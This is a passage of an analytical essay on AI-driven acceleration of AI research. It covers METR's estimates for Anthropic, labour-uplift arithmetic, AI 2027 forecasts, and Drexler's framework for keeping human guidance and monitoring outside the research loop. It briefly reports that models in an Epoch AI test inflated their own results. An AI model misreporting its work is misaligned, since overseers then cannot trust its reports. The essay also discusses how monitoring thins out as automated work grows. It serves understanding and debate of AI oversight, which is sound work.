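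The companies also measure progress differently, each with its own index, baseline period and unreleased models. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions behind a single index, so two indexes could easily give different results for labs that were progressing equally fast. Someone could test this by scoring both companies' internal models on the same benchmarks, dated by when most staff got access, but no one has published such a comparison.

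The published figures don't show whether Anthropic hands more of its research to AI than DeepMind does. Anthropic's 26% is a share of R&D work weighted by staff time, and DeepMind's 88% is a share of code changes, so one company could easily report both.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra works backwards from the doubling in three steps, and the same steps work with a range of values for the weight given to chips.

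The first step separates the two sources of model improvement, better software and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress, and training compute keeps growing at the old rate, all of the acceleration must come from software. For overall progress to be 1.8 times as fast, software must then improve 1 + 0.8/0.5 = 2.6 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

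The second step separates researchers from the chips they use for experiments. If the two combine with an elasticity of 1, and labour has a weight w, the labour uplift needed for a software speed-up of s is

uplift = s^(1/(λw))

With no duplicated work (λ = 1) and equal weights, the uplift is the square of the speed-up, as in Cotra's version. If chips instead have a weight of two-thirds, the estimate that Ho and Whitfill used, the uplift is the cube of the speed-up.

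| Weight of chips | Labour uplift needed if λ = 1 | Labour uplift needed if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| One-third | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| One-half | 6.8 | 15 |
| Two-thirds | 18 | 60 |

The bottom right figure is hard to believe, since it is five times the figure Anthropic's own staff give. If AI did cause most of a doubling, either chips matter less for experiments than Ho and Whitfill assumed, or researchers duplicate little of each other's work.

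The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find, so keeping the new pace takes more labour than reaching it did. Suppose that software efficiency normally triples each year, the returns to software research are 1, and the lab has improved its software 2.6 times as fast for three months. Its software is then about 1.55 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and the next improvement is 1.55 times as hard. With equal weights, the required uplift rises from 6.8 to about 16. Cotra makes a smaller correction, gets about 10, and notes that this fits the 12 times that staff reported. Reasonable inputs to the calculation give anything from 3 to 60, so the fit is less impressive than it seems.

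The required uplift also sets a minimum for α, the automated share of tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, a lab can't exceed its human ceiling, so α has to be high enough for that ceiling to reach the required uplift. The next table gives the minimum α for METR's central estimate and for the two values METR would not have found surprising. The calculation gives chips half the weight, sets λ at 1, attributes 80% of the gain to AI and leaves out the third step.

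| Overall speed-up of progress | Due to AI | Labour uplift needed | Lowest α if σ = 0 | Lowest α if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 2.2 | 54% | 26% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 85% | 53% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 18 | 94% | 67% |

Anthropic's count of 26% matches the floor only in the top row, at σ = 0.61. The central estimate requires an α about twice as high. This isn't a serious contradiction, because the 26% counts only the tasks that Claude leads. An α slightly above one-half looks plausible for a lab where AI writes nearly all the code and people still choose and judge the experiments.

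An α of 85% seems implausible. If research tasks couldn't make up for each other at all (σ = 0), Anthropic's staff would have to be spending less than a sixth of the hours they used to on each unit of research, including time spent checking AI's work. So METR's estimate, if it is right, is modest evidence that σ is well above zero and that Amdahl's formula is too pessimistic for a real lab. The evidence is stronger if ideas are getting harder to find, since an uplift of 16 would need an α of 94% at σ = 0 and 66% at σ = 0.61.

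The calculation's weakest assumption is that AI supplied the extra effort. Faster hiring or more chips for experiments would lower the required uplift, and METR's published evidence on both is thin.

### Will the doubling compound?

Cotra argues that AI that speeds researchers up tenfold would probably help them build the next model sooner, which would then speed them up further. If this continued, a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. She considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

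The forecasters behind AI 2027 changed their minds just as sharply, and now expect a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's whole human research staff, in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Even with his settings, their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up from AI of 1.7 times or more by November 2026. They estimate that the present speed-up is five months ahead of their original scenario.

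Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several extrapolations:

| What they extrapolate | When the superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Research judgement, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's counts of automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

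The first three leave out any further acceleration from automation, so they are conservative in that respect. But all four start from Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it. If AI's contribution to the doubling is overstated, most of these dates shift together. The third also relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. The full model gives a date later than February if it must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because growth since then is slower than in a typical run.

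The results from public models alone can be read as a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in the rate of progress, as Mowshowitz concedes, which would cast doubt on the compounding. Anthropic's own analysis of its index put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the line its earlier models had followed, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the line. The unreleased models suggest more than a single jump, since adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also thought they made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a one-time jump.

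A related explanation is that Mythos was bigger. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A lab that jumps ahead in size gets future capabilities early, but can't keep doing so at the same rate. Todd also doubted that more productive researchers explained the jump, though he could not rule it out. METR's finding about training compute weakens the size explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a lab can put a larger share of the same total compute into one model.

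Improved training methods could have had a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while even if AI does none of the research. But labs were already introducing reasoning models during METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, so the old rate also includes part of that gain.

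A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could double the pace of progress and still be too weak to keep it accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) traces this loop from more capable AI to more research labour, then to more total research effort, and back to more capable AI. He found the first link much stronger than he had thought, because Anthropic gained so much labour from only about two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index. He changed his view of the second link only slightly. The doubling is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps without more chips, but it can't rule out a limit at several times today's pace. Progress could also slow once labs stop scaling up, because some algorithms may work only in larger models. Davidson thinks the evidence favours acceleration, but says it "could still go either way".

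The test that Cunningham and colleagues proposed gives a rough estimate of how far AI research is from a self-sustaining loop. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best models gained about 13.6 points a year on its index. At 1.9 times that rate, the gain over the past year was about 26 points. In the calculation above, AI raised total research effort by a factor of 2.6, or about 4 after accounting for ideas getting harder to find, which is roughly 4% to 5% more effort per point. A self-sustaining loop needs about 15% more effort per point if the returns to software research are 1, and 7% if they are 2.1.

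But the average may hide a recent rise. If AI supplied nearly all of the extra effort in the last six months, the rate was about twice as high, between 7% and 11% per point, which would pass the easier version of the test and fail the harder one. Lifland and colleagues expect the rate to keep rising, since each point on the index now seems to add more uplift than the last. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, and those bottlenecks would determine whether the rate can keep rising.

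## Drexler's "asymptotically recursive" improvement

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described this feedback loop years before anyone could measure its strength. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued his *Reframing Superintelligence* as a technical report in 2019, a month before OpenAI published GPT-2. The report grew out of documents he had been sharing with AI safety researchers since December 2016.

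Many of those researchers pictured advanced AI as a single agent that rewrites itself until it far surpasses people. Drexler thought this picture owed more to ideas about human minds than to the way companies build AI. He proposed treating AI as a growing set of services, an idea he called Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task, such as translating a text, done for a client within limits on time and resources. One of these services is developing new services, and a set of AI systems that can do this can keep extending its range without any single system having to improve itself.

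Drexler expects AI to take over more and more of AI research, which the report's abstract describes as "potentially leading to asymptotically recursive improvement of AI technologies in distributed systems". By "distributed" he means that the improvement happens across many tools and teams, as it does in research today, rather than inside one agent.

### The argument in three steps

The argument behind the phrase is short:

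1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up every human task, a piece at a time.
2. The AI research tasks that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. Therefore, advances in AI will let people automate and speed up every AI research task, a piece at a time.

The conclusion follows if the first step is true, and Drexler adopts that step "by hypothesis". He is addressing people who expect AI to match humans at everything, so they can't also believe that AI research will always need humans. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he recalled a senior person at DeepMind who thought that choosing hyperparameters, the settings researchers fix before training a model, would require human judgement. Drexler replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" A DeepMind paper then described a method that chose hyperparameters better than people did.

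Even if the first step is correct, it doesn't show how long automation will take. Drexler points out that his model needs no assumptions about the "pace or sequence" in which AI takes over research tasks. The argument is therefore very general, but it would be just as valid if the last task took 500 years to automate instead of five.

The argument also doesn't show how much work people will have left. AI could eventually take over every task that exists today while the human share, 1 − α, stayed well above zero, because research keeps creating new tasks. Suppose that each year AI takes over half of the work that only people can do, and new human-only work then replaces a tenth of everything the lab does. No task stays human for long, but the human share settles at about 18%. If AI took over nine-tenths of the human work each year, the share would still settle at about 11%. Some experts at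 the Georgetown workshop expected research to go this way, and the "meta-work" at Anthropic is an early example.

Drexler did not expect full automation soon. When he wrote, programs could already search for good neural network designs, but a person had to define the search space, the set of designs the program could choose from. He expected new search spaces, fundamental innovations, and the definition of tasks to depend on "human insight for some time to come". That still describes the division of work in late 2026 fairly well.

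He also warned that thinking only about full automation would distract people from the effects of partial automation. AI that merely implements and tests human ideas faster can already speed up the next round of automation. Tadepalli's model supports him, because in it a lab that has automated half its tasks gains more from each improvement than one that has automated nearly all of them.

### Three things the phrase could mean

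In mathematics, a quantity approaches a limit asymptotically if it gets ever closer without necessarily reaching it. When someone at the 2018 talk asked Drexler what he meant by the word, he answered, "I think I'm abusing the term asymptotic". He meant a process that keeps widening the range of tasks AI can do and improving its skill at each one, and he said he would be happy to hear a better word.

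The wording of the 2019 report allows at least three meanings, which lead to very different predictions.

| Possible meaning | Drexler's words | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of research approaches 100% | "asymptotically complete" automation | New human tasks stop appearing, or AI takes them over almost at once |
| AI systems build their successors with less and less human involvement | feedback loops that "tighten" | People hold up less and less of each research cycle |
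| Progress speeds up without limit | a pace with "no obvious limits" | The human share shrinks fast enough, and AI gets cheaper to run fast enough |

Drexler's three steps best support the claim that AI's share of research will approach 100%. But a rising share doesn't guarantee faster progress, as Jones and Tonetti found for American business since 1950. Tadepalli's equations make the human share shrink towards zero in every simulation, and AI technology improves without limit. Progress still slows in the long run in 51% of the simulations.

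Tightening feedback loops would eventually lead to AI systems that build their successors without people. Some AI developers now estimate when this will happen. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later he wrote that each version of Claude might then build the next "without human involvement", as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported. Drexler expected AI research to approach full automation gradually, with no sudden break.

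Progress can slow down even in a fully closed loop, where AI does all the research. The pace then depends on r, the returns to software research. If r is 0.8 and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, each doubling of software efficiency takes 19% longer than the one before, so the eleventh takes more than five times as long as the first.

Progress that speeds up without limit is the most demanding of the three. It requires both of Tadepalli's conditions, and if people always keep 1% of the tasks, the acceleration eventually ends however efficient the AI becomes. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks prevent explosive growth unless AI takes over tasks fast enough. Drexler writes that the pace has "no obvious limits", but in that passage he doesn't discuss ideas getting harder to find or a shortage of chips.

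Elsewhere in the report, Drexler makes the more careful claim that automation can raise "the yield of AI progress per unit of human effort" without obvious bound. That could be true even if progress never sped up. A lab that kept its old pace with 10 researchers instead of 1,000 would have raised the yield a hundredfold.

### Oversight that research doesn't wait for

People may keep part of the work for the sake of oversight, even when AI could do it. Section 24 of Drexler's report addresses the worry that competing companies will drop human involvement because it slows them down. Drexler replies that only some kinds of involvement slow research. *Participation* means acting inside the research loop, where a person may hold up the next step. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results, for example by trying a new component in a product and feeding the score back to the research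 systems. *Monitoring* means watching what information the systems exchange, how they use resources and what their products can do, so that people can step in if something looks dangerous.

Drexler argues that guidance and monitoring can happen outside the loop, where they cause no delay. His argument depends on separating basic research, which produces algorithms, training methods and tools, from applications, which act on the world. He thinks basic research needs little human intervention because its products can go straight into more basic research. Applications often need people throughout, but companies develop them outside the loop. A company could therefore run basic research at full speed and keep the human roles that safety depends on.

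In terms of Amdahl's law, human work then limits speed only when research has to wait for it. Some research already works this way. In Anthropic's experiment on weak models supervising strong ones, the agents worked alone once people had written the scoring rule. A lab would still have to check their best method at full scale before building on it. Drexler would call that check guidance, but any research that depends on its result has to wait.

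Code review at Anthropic has the same problem. It became a bottleneck because code written by agents had to wait for a person to read it. Even work that sounds like monitoring slows progress if the next step can't start until the person has finished.

How much waiting slows progress also depends on how often it happens. Suppose a lab takes six months to build each new model, and managers need four days to approve the main training run. The approval adds about 2% to the development time. Even if AI cut everything else to 20 days, the approval would take up only a sixth of the cycle.

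Suppose instead that each experiment takes two days, and the result then waits half a day for a researcher to judge it. If AI and better software cut the two days to two hours, the cycle becomes about four times faster. Even if the experiment took no time at all, the half-day wait would keep the cycle from becoming more than five times faster.

Monitoring avoids the delay, but a team of fixed size reads a smaller fraction of the work as agents produce more. A team that can read 1,000 records of agents' work a week covers a tenth of them if agents produce 10,000 a week, but only a thousandth if they produce a million. Drexler expected AI critics to check other AI systems, and systems that could predict human approval to ask people for advice only when they were unsure. This saves human hours, but the lab then has to trust the AI critics, and the models in Epoch AI's test inflated their own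 results.

People who stop taking part in research may also lose the understanding they need to guide it. Toner and colleagues report that some observers expect fully automated research to impair people's ability to understand and control AI. Anthropic says that securing and monitoring AI systems will become much more important if those systems can build their own successors.

According to the blog post *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the company also considers research taste and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) the hardest parts of the work for AI. Guidance and monitoring depend on those skills, so AI will probably be slow to take over the roles that Drexler leaves to people.

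Competition also threatens human involvement, because, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out, the company that automates first could gain a decisive advantage. Drexler's distinction makes this less worrying, since a company can remove people from the loop and still keep its monitors. But monitors offer protection only if they can stop a run, and a company in a race may be reluctant to let them.

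Drexler expected senior decision-makers to keep authority over strategic choices, where he thought quality mattered more than speed. A lab can use his distinction to reduce the share of work it chooses to leave to people, but some of that share will remain as long as any result has to wait for a person.

### What Drexler has written since

In 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He thought its abstract model fitted reality "quite well", even though language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can translate, write code and criticise a plan. He conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He also noted that the strongly recursive basic research discussed in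 section 24 had not happened yet.

By 2025 Drexler sounded more certain, calling the comprehensive automation of research "a question of timelines, not outcomes" in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*. He had reached the same conclusion from a hypothesis in 2019, and the 2025 essay supports it more with examples than with a new argument. For instance, researchers used to work out by hand the gradients used to adjust a network during training. Theano and later programs automated that work, which opened the field to far more people. Drexler calls this kind of feedback "human-mediated" because people use the tools to build the next ones.

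The essay comes close to the economists' weak-link models in one place, where Drexler writes that relaxing a single bottleneck brings only incremental change and that breaking all of them would mean a revolution. Anthropic is somewhere between these two cases, and Drexler gives no way to calculate what happens there. He treats timelines as the only open question, and they are what a lab or a regulator most needs to know.

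He also writes that AI already improves itself recursively, through thousands of tools that each make some research task easier. That is true, but by Cunningham and colleagues' test even Anthropic's loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself.

In a follow-up, *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, Drexler predicts that automation will cut some expert work, such as linking AI models together, from months to days. The most important question would then be which systems to build first. But by Amdahl's law, a team that spends half its time on such work would work less than twice as fast overall. Drexler advises researchers to pursue important goals even when they are hard, because the difficulty is temporary. That is sound advice if the difficulty lies in building things, but research judgement has been slower to automate, so a goal that depends on it may stay hard for longer.

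Drexler's work is hard to score as a forecast because he says it "is not an exercise in prediction". He writes this in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of essays, where he also finds that developments align with his framework. The sympathetic guide *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* describes his aim as showing readers what people *could* build. It also lists questions he says little about, including which effects of AI will come first and what happens if only a few companies can afford to build the largest models.

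Some statements in the 2019 report are specific enough to check. Drexler expected human roles to shift "from technical implementation to general task description and performance evaluation", which is close to what Anthropic's staff now do. He expected automation to arrive gradually within ordinary development work, and it has. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues divided the work among separate roles, much as he imagined services calling on other services.

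Drexler was less accurate about where the research would happen. In one heading of his report, he predicted that AI research capacity would be "distributed widely". *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from the US think tank the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), instead expects automation to be concentrated in a few frontier labs. It predicts that each lab's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that nearly all of these workers will be AI. Drexler did note in another section that accelerating progress could lead to strong centralisation.

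An AI workforce made up of copies of a few models also weakens Drexler's plan for oversight. He wanted diverse, independent AI systems to compete with and criticise one another, and he called this diversity essential to independent checks. If one model writes the code, reviews it and monitors the agents, an error it tends to miss can get through every check. A lab can reduce this risk by using models from other developers or by having people check more of the work, though the latter would add back human labour.
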